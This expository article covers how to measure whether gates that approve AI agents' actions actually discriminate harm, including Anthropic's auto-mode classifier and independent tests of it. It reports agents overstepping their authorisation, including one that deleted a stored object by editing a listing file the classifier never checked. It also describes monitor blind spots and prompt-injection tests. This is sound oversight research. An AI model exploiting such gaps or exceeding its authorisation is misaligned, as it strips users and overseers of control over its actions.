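# Detecting base-rate collapse in accept-or-reject gates that check AI actions

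## Accept-or-reject gates and why a constant answer can look accurate

An accept-or-reject gate checks each action an AI system proposes, and the action takes effect only if the gate accepts it. The proposal may be a shell command, a refund, an answer to a customer or an edit to the system's own instructions. The gate may be a person who clicks "approve", a second language model that reads the proposal, or an ordinary program. Developers put gates in front of AI agents (systems that act through software tools as well as writing text) because some bad actions are easy to stop beforehand but impossible to undo. The obvious way to evaluate a gate is to measure how often it is right. This is misleading when almost every proposal is harmless, because a gate that accepts everything will then nearly always be right.

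*FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking the claims of financial agents, ends in a gate that reaches its verdict with program code alone. The gate accepts when every required check passes and rejects when a check proves a violation. By contrast, Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, describe a platform that repairs its own agents and uses a language model to approve the repairs. The platform derives a change from records of an agent's failures (in their running example, an instruction that an airline agent should confirm before cancelling a booking). It then asks an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other systems, whether the change should go live. If no person signs off, the judge's verdict is the only evidence that the new agent is better than the old one.

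Some gates have a third verdict. The *FinVerify* gate abstains when it finds no violation but cannot complete a required check. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the programs that run agents, allows a narrow verdict of "incapacity". A gate may return it if the request is malformed or a reference file is missing, but never because the agent submitted empty work, since "nothing to check" is itself a finding. An abstention counts as a rejection if it stops the action and as an acceptance if it lets the action through. A gate that abstains on everything therefore gives a constant answer, just as one that accepts everything does.

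"Base-rate collapse" is when a gate's answer stops depending on the case and settles on the most common one. The base rate is the share of cases reaching the gate that are bad. The term is not settled, and related terms in the literature only partly overlap with it. Wang and Qi use "silent gate collapse" for a gate that works in one configuration but does no real checking in another, with no error message. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) use "verifier collapse" for a model that came to reject nearly every solution during training, right or wrong, which they attribute to unbalanced training examples. In *Sci-CoE*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the permissive version, where lax and repetitive checks agree with one another and no longer distinguish good answers from bad. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls much the same thing "always-yes collapse". In all these failures the verdict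 carries no information about the case, but the constant answer can be either a rejection or an acceptance, and it need not be related to the base rate.

### 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are harmful, a base rate of 2%. Each action has a reference label, which is a trusted judgement of whether it was harmful. Every action falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and whether the gate accepts or rejects it. The counts are for Gate A, which accepts everything, and Gate B, which rejects 16 of the harmful actions and 98 of the harmless ones.

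| Verdict | Harmful (20) | Harmless (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Caught (A: 0, B: 16) | Falsely blocked (A: 0, B: 98) |
| Accept | Falsely accepted (A: 20, B: 4) | Correctly accepted (A: 980, B: 882) |

The catch rate, also called recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful actions that the gate rejects. It is 0 for Gate A and 80% for Gate B. The false-accept rate is one minus the catch rate. The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that the gate rejects, which is 0 for Gate A and 10% for Gate B. Accuracy is the share of all actions on which the gate is right. Gate A is right on 980 of 1,000 actions (98%) and Gate B on 898 (89.8%), so Gate A's accuracy is 8.2 points higher even though it catches no harmful actions.

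The 8.2-point difference comes entirely from the 114 actions that Gate B rejects, because the two gates agree on all the others. Gate B is right on 16 of the 114, and Gate A is right on the other 98. A gate is therefore more accurate than one that accepts everything only if more than half of its rejections are correct, and only about 14% of Gate B's are.

To make as few errors as possible, a gate should reject an action only when it is more likely harmful than not. Before the gate looks at the action, the odds of harm are 1 to 49, so the evidence against it must be more than 49 times as likely to appear if the action is harmful as if it is harmless. If no action in the traffic offers evidence that strong, the gate makes the fewest errors by accepting them all. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) shows that, for classifiers in general, past a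 certain degree of imbalance even the case that looks most like the rare class is assigned to the common one. The paper calls this the "catastrophic" regime. A gate can therefore end up giving a constant answer without any bug, because its builders optimised it for accuracy.

Human reviewers can also look accurate while giving a constant answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) study whether a model's explanations help people and other models spot its wrong answers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, they note that if the model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer without reading any explanations is 90% accurate. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) reports a real case in which a heavily compressed model gave the same label to every item on three standard language tests and still had respectable accuracy.

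### Measures on which a constant gate scores zero

The simplest repair is a subtraction. Youden's J, which comes from the assessment of diagnostic tests in medicine, is the catch rate minus the false-block rate:

J = catch rate − false-block rate

Gate A gets 0 − 0 = 0. A gate that rejects everything gets 1 − 1 = 0. Gate B gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and a perfect gate gets 1. A negative J means the gate rejects harmless actions at a higher rate than harmful ones, so reversing its verdicts would improve it.

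Both terms are necessary. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an acceptance test for a medical triage model that measured only the catch rate for critical cases. This was defensible, because missing a critical case is the failure that matters most. But a model can raise that rate by labelling every doubtful case critical, or every case. The test passed a model that did roughly this and failed a better model that still distinguished all three triage classes.

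Balanced accuracy is the mean of the catch rate and the share of harmless cases that the gate accepts. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it is J on another scale. Any constant gate gets 0.5, and Gate B gets 0.85. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses balanced accuracy to compare LLM judges given only a system's output with judges also given the material the output is supposed to agree with. On one collection of labelled examples, the best judge without the material scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. These scores convert to J values of 0.17 and 0.55, a roughly threefold difference in how well the judges separated good from bad. Plain accuracy could have understated or exaggerated that difference, depending on the mix of examples.

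Neither J nor balanced accuracy depends on how common harm is, so both are good for detecting collapse but bad for predicting how reliable a gate's verdicts will be in practice. That requires the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a verdict is for a bad case than for a good one. A rejection by Gate B has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, which raises the odds of harm from 1:49 to 8:49. This is the 14% probability (8/57) given above. An acceptance has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, about 0.22, and lowers the probability of harm from 2% to about 0.45%. Both verdicts are informative, but about six of every seven alarms are false, so users may well stop reading them.

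*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that try to predict harmful behaviour before it happens, calculates the share of correct alarms at a base rate of 8%. This is an estimate of the share of real user queries that are malicious, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. The benchmark calls a monitor "informative" if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. Gate B would meet the first condition but fail the second, since about 41% of its alarms would be correct at that base rate. Detecting collapse requires a weaker definition, under which a gate is uninformative if it is no more likely to raise an alarm for bad cases than for good ones. Gate B is informative in this sense but may still raise too many false alarms to deploy.

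The likelihood ratio can also mislead, because a gate can have a high ratio and still miss most harmful actions. If a gate rejects only one action and that action is harmful, its ratio for rejections is infinite, but its catch rate is 5%. Gate A never rejects, so its ratio for rejections is undefined.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and reference labels, and runs from −1 to 1. In terms of the four cells and their totals:

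MCC = (caught × correctly accepted − falsely blocked × falsely accepted) / √(rejected × accepted × harmful × harmless)

Gate B's MCC is about 0.31. For Gate A the formula gives 0/0, because its "rejected" row is empty, and the usual convention sets the result to 0. This is reasonable, because a gate that rejected a few actions at random would have an average MCC of 0, however few it rejected. Wang and Qi choose MCC over accuracy for this purpose and give a verifier that approves everything a score of 0. The formula also gives 0/0 when the reference labels are all the same. This happened in one of their tests, which had only four applicable cases, and they rightly report no value for it. A test set with no bad cases cannot show whether a gate would catch one, so a 0 would wrongly count against the gate.

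MCC varies with the base rate. If half of the 1,000 actions were harmful and Gate B kept its catch rate of 80% and its false-block rate of 10%, its MCC would be 0.70. The same gate can therefore have an MCC of 0.31 on one test set and 0.70 on another. MCC also doesn't show which kind of error a gate makes more often. Wang and Qi found two verifiers with almost equal MCCs, one leaning towards false acceptances and the other towards false rejections.

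All these figures also depend on a small number of harmful cases. Gate B caught 16 of 20 harmful actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92% for its catch rate. The 980 harmless actions don't narrow that interval, because the catch rate is measured only on harmful ones.

### The argument for balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, most of them at Meta, give the fullest recent case for choosing LLM judges by J or, equivalently, by balanced accuracy. Their starting point is a particular job. A developer wants to know which of several models misbehaves more often, and has a judge count the bad responses from each. Let x be the true share of bad responses from a model. A judge with a given catch rate and false-block rate will report the share

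y = catch rate × x + false-block rate × (1 − x)

and if two models truly differ by some amount, the reported difference is that amount multiplied by J. With Gate B as the judge, a model that misbehaves 2% of the time appears to misbehave 11.4% of the time, and one that misbehaves 4% of the time appears at 12.8%. A true gap of 2 points has shrunk to 1.4. With a constant judge every gap shrinks to nothing and all models look alike. J is therefore the fraction of the signal that survives the judge.

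They add three requirements for a good measure: it should not change with the mix of good and bad cases in the test set, it should not depend on which class is called "positive", and it should reflect performance on both classes. Accuracy fails the first. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, fails the first two, and so does the F1 score, which combines precision with the catch rate and leaves out correctly accepted cases. Measures of agreement between raters, such as Cohen's kappa, correct for chance in a way that depends on the class mix. AUROC, which measures how well scores rank cases, meets the requirements but needs a score, whereas J needs only verdicts and so applies equally to a human reviewer.

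One of their examples comes from a real safety test with 83 violations among 1,000 responses. One judge caught 76% of the violations with a false-block rate of about 15%, and the other caught 57% with a false-block rate of about 8%. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). They also simulated 100,000 contests in which a developer picks one of three judges and uses it to rank five models. Picking by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. But the simulated judges' catch rates and false-block rates were drawn at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. Developers are hopefully choosing among better judges, so the margins might be different in practice.

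The point about constant answers applies fully to gates, because J is 0 for any constant answer at any base rate. The argument about choosing the better of two working judges is more doubtful, because a gate stops particular actions rather than estimating a percentage, and each mistake affects people. In the safety test, the first judge caught 16 more violations than the second but raised 64 more false alarms, or four per extra catch. Choosing by accuracy means accepting at most one extra false alarm per extra catch. Choosing by balanced accuracy means accepting up to 917/83, about eleven, because good responses outnumbered bad ones by that ratio. In the 1,000-action example, the limit would be 49. None of these limits reflects how much harm a missed violation or a false alarm does, which is what should determine the threshold. Collot and colleagues recommend looking at the four cells alongside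 the summary, and concede that a safety team may have good reason to put the catch rate first.

### Constant verdicts and uninformative scores

So far a bad gate has been a constant gate. The two come apart in both directions.

Gate C rejects 2% of actions at random, so a harmful action is no more likely to be rejected than a harmless one. Its catch rate and false-block rate are both 2%, J is 0 on average, and a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1. Its log still looks healthy, because it rejects about 20 of every 1,000 actions, which matches the number of harmful actions, and its accuracy is about 96.1%. In about a third of batches of 1,000 actions, it will catch at least one harmful action by luck, which somebody may take as proof that it works. Checking that a gate sometimes rejects actions would not reveal that Gate C's rejections are random.

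Gate D gives each action a suspicion score and rejects the action if the score is at least 0.5. Suppose it gives 0.10 to every harmless action and 0.30 to every harmful one. No score reaches the threshold, so Gate D, like Gate A, accepts everything and has an accuracy of 98% and a J of 0. But its scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones perfectly, so lowering the threshold to 0.2 would let it catch all 20 harmful actions without blocking any harmless ones.

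AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, detects this. The curve plots the catch rate against the false-block rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random bad case gets a more suspicious score than a random good one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the gate ranks bad cases above good ones no better than chance. Gate D has an AUROC of 1.

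| Measure | Gate A: accepts all | Gate B: catches 16, falsely blocks 98 | Gate C: rejects 2% at random (on average) | Gate D: perfect ranking, threshold too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 89.8% | 96.1% | 98% |
| J | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MCC | 0 (convention) | 0.31 | 0 | 0 (convention) |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | undefined | 8 | 1 | undefined |
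| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 1 |

Gates A and C are uninformative, and no change of threshold can help them, so they need replacing. Gate D is miscalibrated. Its score separates bad actions from good, but its threshold or stated probabilities are wrong, and correcting them is an afternoon's work. A and D produce identical verdict logs, so telling them apart requires the scores. For a human reviewer who approves everything, that would presumably mean asking how suspicious each action looked, since a click on "approve" doesn't record the reviewer's doubts.

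Real systems come close to both types. *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization* (2026) concerns detectors that learn to reproduce a fixed target on normal data and score a new input by how far their output is from that target. The paper proves that if such a detector learns its task perfectly, its error is zero everywhere within the range of its training data, on abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. All scores are then equal, and AUROC is 1/2. In the experiments, AUROC declined only partially, falling from its peak by 0.128 in one type of detector and by 0.017 in another, while the training loss kept improving. Changing the threshold cannot reverse either kind of decline, because it does not change how the scores rank the inputs.

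*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studies a gate similar to Gate D. It uses a probe, a small classifier that works on a video model's internal states, to tell whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probe was set up on data where half of the cases were "ready". On new data where only 13% to 29% were, the old threshold of 0.5 called almost everything ready. Refitting the threshold on just eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the accuracy gap between the old threshold and the best possible one, a gap that averaged 0.23. But even the best possible threshold beat a constant answer of "not ready" by at most 0.028 in accuracy, because at such base rates accuracy barely reflects how well the probe separates ready cases from the rest. On data that was already balanced, refitting with eight labels made the results worse.

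AUROC can also mislead because it covers every threshold, including those nobody would use. For example, a gate might give its 49 highest scores to harmless actions, the next 20 to the harmful ones, and lower scores to the remaining harmless actions. Each harmful action then outranks 931 of the 980 harmless ones, so AUROC is high, at 0.95. But if the gate can reject only 40 actions, it will catch none of the harmful ones. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether a score of 0.30 means a 30% chance of harm.

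### Perfectly calibrated and useless

That last question is about calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A gate's probabilities are calibrated if about 30% of the actions it gives a 30% chance of harm turn out to be harmful, and the same holds for every other probability it outputs.

If a gate reports a 2% chance of harm for each of the 1,000 actions, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because exactly 2% of the actions are harmful. But since every action gets the same forecast, the forecasts can't help anyone decide which ones to stop.

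The Brier score makes it possible to see both facts at once. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, so lower is better. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recounts, Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

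Reliability and resolution are calculated by grouping actions by their stated probability of harm. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its actual frequency of harm, weighted by group size. Despite the name, a high value is bad. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency of harm and the overall base rate, again weighted by group size, and a high value is good. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and no gate can change it.

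A gate that always outputs 2% has only one group. The frequency of harm in that group equals both the forecast and the base rate, so reliability and resolution are both 0. The Brier score is 0.0196. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) sets out an equivalent form in which resolution is the variance of the frequency of harm across the different forecasts, which is zero when every forecast is the same. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that the same decomposition exists for every strictly proper score, meaning every score on which a forecaster does best, on average, only by stating the true probability. The zero resolution therefore doesn't depend on squaring the errors.

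The example gates fill in the rest.

| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Gate D's scores (0.10 and 0.30) | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Gate B's verdicts, read as 100% and 0% | 0.0843 | 0.0019 | 0.0196 | 0.1020 |
| Gate B's verdicts, read as 14% and 0.45% | 0 | 0.0019 | 0.0196 | 0.0177 |

With these scores, Gate D ties with the gate that always states 2%. The constant gate is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, while Gate D has perfect discrimination but is so poorly calibrated that the penalty cancels the gain. The uncorrected Gate B does five times worse than the constant forecast, because it treats every rejected action as certain to be harmful when only 14% of them are. The overall Brier score is thus no better than accuracy at telling a gate worth repairing from an uninformative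 one. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* suggests that a useful forecast should have more resolution than reliability penalty. That seems right as a test of a forecast in its present state, but as a test of whether to keep the gate, it would rule out both Gate D and the uncorrected Gate B.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) divides the score more helpfully. It recalibrates the forecasts by replacing each stated probability with how often the event occurred when that probability was stated, and calls the difference between the scores before and after miscalibration. This also deals with a practical difficulty, since Murphy's formula is exact only when the forecasts take a limited number of distinct values. Recalibration lowers Gate D's score from 0.0196 to 0 and Gate B's from 0.1020 to 0.0177. It does not change the score of the gate that always states 2%.

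## Permission prompts and the model reviewers that replaced them in coding tools

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, so the user was the gate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

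Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and neither figure proves that people have stopped reading. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, which is more suggestive because it shows that they do refuse things when they look at them. But users may also reject a harmless plan because it is clumsy or does not do what they asked. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore reflects both a difference in attention and a difference in what there is to reject.

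Many users have also turned off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

To measure a catch rate, someone has to know which prompts are bad, and the easiest way to know is to plant them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran in either case.) Anthropic put the same commands to auto mode, a model-based classifier that approves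 or blocks actions in the user's place. The published totals determine all four cells:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

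The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

These are only catch rates. Anthropic reports no false-block rate from the study for either the testers or auto mode, and a gate that blocked everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. The nearest substitute for the testers' false-block rate is the 3% of prompts that ordinary users reject. On that basis, testers were about 4.5 times as likely to reject a planted dangerous command as an ordinary one (13.6/3), but only about 1.7 times as likely after 50 prompts (5/3). J, the catch rate minus the false-block rate, would be about 0.11 overall and 0.02 after 50 prompts, which would make the testers close to a constant gate by that point.

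The ratios are rough because the numerator comes from paid testers and the denominator from users at work. Presumably some of those users were right to reject the prompt and others had changed their minds. If the testers rejected 5% of ordinary prompts, their late ratio would be 1, and their clicks would not help distinguish dangerous prompts from ordinary ones.

The study has other limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not guarding their own code, and someone who knows an environment is disposable may approve a deletion without believing it is safe. That would make the catch rate lower than a developer's on a production server, although knowing about the evaluation may have raised it. A classifier reading the text should also find "clearly dangerous" commands the easiest to catch. And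 unless Anthropic randomised the position of the dangerous prompt, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, perhaps by clicking faster. These problems don't seem large enough to explain a 75-point gap, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of how a careful engineer would perform when their own work is at risk.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups of users.

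People do much better in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, for a J of about 0.54 and a likelihood ratio of about 10 for a rejection. Most of the actions were less dangerous than a destructive shell command (such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages), yet people caught a far larger share of them. But the study differs from Anthropic's in at least three ways: the prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and 39% of the actions were bad.

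### Rare targets, habit and unreadable commands

Researchers have studied the last of those differences in visual search experiments, where people look for a target in a picture and report whether it is there. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a target more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses in their experiments rose from 7% to 30% when the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

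Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so half the cases they saw showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than in that session.

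A permission prompt, like a mammogram, stays on screen until the person reviewing it responds. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts screening images with the signals in older vigilance experiments, which appeared briefly and vanished. Because the prompt doesn't vanish, someone who misses the danger in it has usually stopped reading too soon or never started.

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people miss rare targets, and each corresponds to a kind of bad gate. One is a habit of response. After enough negatives, people answer "absent" before they finish looking, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes. This resembles a miscalibrated gate whose threshold has drifted too high. The other is that people give up searching earlier. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most such misses to observers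 who answered without ever looking at the target. A reviewer who hasn't looked at the dangerous part of a command has no evidence about it, so being stricter would only add random rejections.

Researchers have had little success with the remedies they have tried. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, but they also raised false alarms, as lowering the threshold for reporting a target would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into the workload was no more sensitive than having two people read every image.

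Rarity alone probably doesn't explain why the 1,053 testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, compared with 30% in the 2005 experiment. They missed about 83% even early in a session, before they had much chance to learn that danger was rare or to get tired, though they may have brought a habit of approving prompts from work. Yan's results don't support a simple effect of the base rate either. In another of her conditions, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions on its own and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreaching ones. Overreaching actions made up 70% of these prompts, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them, slightly less than when they reviewed every action. Both base rates are far above those at which targets count as rare, so her results don't show what happens at 1%.

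An alternative explanation is that people approve permission prompts out of habit carried over from other software. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that people accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

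Users may also approve harmful commands because the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents, and in 31 of them the user had approved a command whose effects the prompt did not show. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, and reading the prompt more carefully would not reveal that. Showing fewer prompts might cure fatigue, but it would not supply this missing information.

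Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models reviewer fatigue in isolation. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of prompts, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional prompt, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 prompts, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while the best policy sent 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan states that this pattern follows from the assumed decline and does not describe a real reviewer. Anthropic's testers started with a catch rate of 17% rather than 100%, which suggests that initial reliability deserves at least as much attention as the decline.

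### Auto mode's two stages

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that commercial agents often offer a reviewing model as the only alternative to asking the user for permission. Such a model is now the normal gate in Claude Code. Anthropic made auto mode, which uses the reviewing model, the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start in it on every plan.

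Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, skip the classifier, as does anything the user's own narrower rules allow. Edits to files inside the project directory also skip it, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking outputs a single token to allow or block the action. If the token is "allow", the action runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material in a second stage, this time reasoning before it decides. In both stages the model sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removed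 tool output because hostile instructions enter through it.

Anthropic estimated the false-block rate from 10,000 real actions by its own employees, and the catch rate from 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent did more than the user had authorised. The first three rows below are Anthropic's figures or simple conversions of them, and the other rows are calculated from those.

| | Stage one alone | Both stages |
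|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (false-accept rate) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Catch rate | 93.4% | 83% |
| False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| J | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | 11 | 207 |
| Share of rejections that are correct, if 2% of actions are bad | 18% | 81% |

By J, the first stage alone and the full pipeline are almost equally good, but a rejection by the full pipeline is about 19 times stronger evidence of harm. Among 1,000 actions of which 20 are harmful, adding the second stage lets about 2 more harmful actions through and rejects about 79 fewer harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is. The second stage clearly makes sense for a tool meant to avoid interrupting people, but a developer guarding a production database might prefer the first stage alone.

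The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%, so J for the whole pipeline could be anywhere from about 0.70 to 0.90. The 0.4% corresponds to 40 of 10,000 actions and has an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. (The 6.6% for stage one is not a whole number of cases out of 52, so it is presumably an average over several runs.)

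The choice of the 52 cases adds uncertainty that confidence intervals don't cover. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or it was flagged afterwards. The sample therefore omits dangerous actions that went unnoticed, which may well also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. It might treat a request to clean up a pull request as consent to overwrite the branch's history. These misses therefore came from misreading the request and had little to do with a general leaning towards "allow". In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August study is consistent with this, but suggests that few people review so carefully.

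The August post also reports two outside tests with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, including attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, but there is no matching false-block rate to show whether it also blocked more harmless actions. In the other test, the company Trajectory Labs measured whether hostile text in web pages and tool results could lead an agent into a harmful action. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the models themselves resisted almost every attack and left the gate very little to stop. The test is therefore good evidence about the whole product but almost none about the classifier's catch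 rate. Willison (2026), a software developer who has written extensively about such attacks, said he would like more independent confirmation.

### Independent tests of auto mode

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published the first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs, restarting a service or deleting stale branches and files. The requests varied in how clearly they specified the items they covered, but a fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised. These items were next to others that belonged to different people or tickets. Claude Code carried out the requests in isolated containers, and a language model compared each of its 253 state-changing actions with the rule. A person checked 50 of the model's labels and agreed with 44.

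| Actions | Bad actions blocked | Good actions blocked | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 of 142 (19.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | −0.01 |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 27 of 91 (29.7%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | −0.02 |
| All, low-risk environments | 8 of 67 (11.9%) | 6 of 65 (9.2%) | 0.03 |
| All, high-risk environments | 19 of 75 (25.3%) | 16 of 46 (34.8%) | −0.09 |

On these requests, auto mode was an uninformative gate, or close to one, because it blocked good and bad actions at almost the same rate. A rejection had a likelihood ratio of 0.93. When actions affected production systems, the classifier blocked more of both the good and the bad ones, as if its threshold had moved while its ranking stayed useless. Its output was still far from constant, like that of the random Gate C, and it rejected 49 of the 160 actions it checked.

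The samples are small, and even if all 160 actions were independent, which they were not, J could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.12. The classifier may also have done somewhat better on some of the pooled tasks. For job cancellations, the counts imply that it blocked 15 of the 30 bad commands it saw and 6 of the 17 good ones, a J of about 0.15. Ji and colleagues stress that they built the test to be hard, used a single agent model and ran each request once, so their miss rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17% on ordinary work. The same gate can have a J of 0.83 on one kind of traffic and about 0 on another, so a developer needs to know which kind resembles their own.

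The other 93 actions, or 36.8%, never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. Of these, 51 were bad. For instance, when the usual command for deleting a stored file was unavailable, the agent edited the file that listed the stored objects and removed the entry. Ji and colleagues saw no sign that the agent was trying to evade the gate. It used whatever tool was available, and the gate covered only some of them. Auto mode missed 70.3% of the bad actions the classifier saw and 81.0% of all bad actions, and retuning the classifier can't remove that difference.

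A second test appeared in October, from researchers promoting a competing gate. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They gave each task a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A gate that sees only the request and the command can't tell the twins apart, so its J must be 0 apart from chance, however capable its model is.

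With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, against 71.6% with no gate, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. The difference in harm is nine tasks in 102, which could easily be luck. In the same experiment, a safety classifier called Qwen3Guard blocked no command on any of the 204 tasks, making it a truly constant gate, yet the harm rate with it was 67.6%, four points lower than with no gate. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's rules and two-stage design with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so this was not quite Anthropic's product. On another benchmark, SABER, which has 682 tasks with more varied dangers, harm fell from 19.7% without a gate to 14.8% with auto mode.

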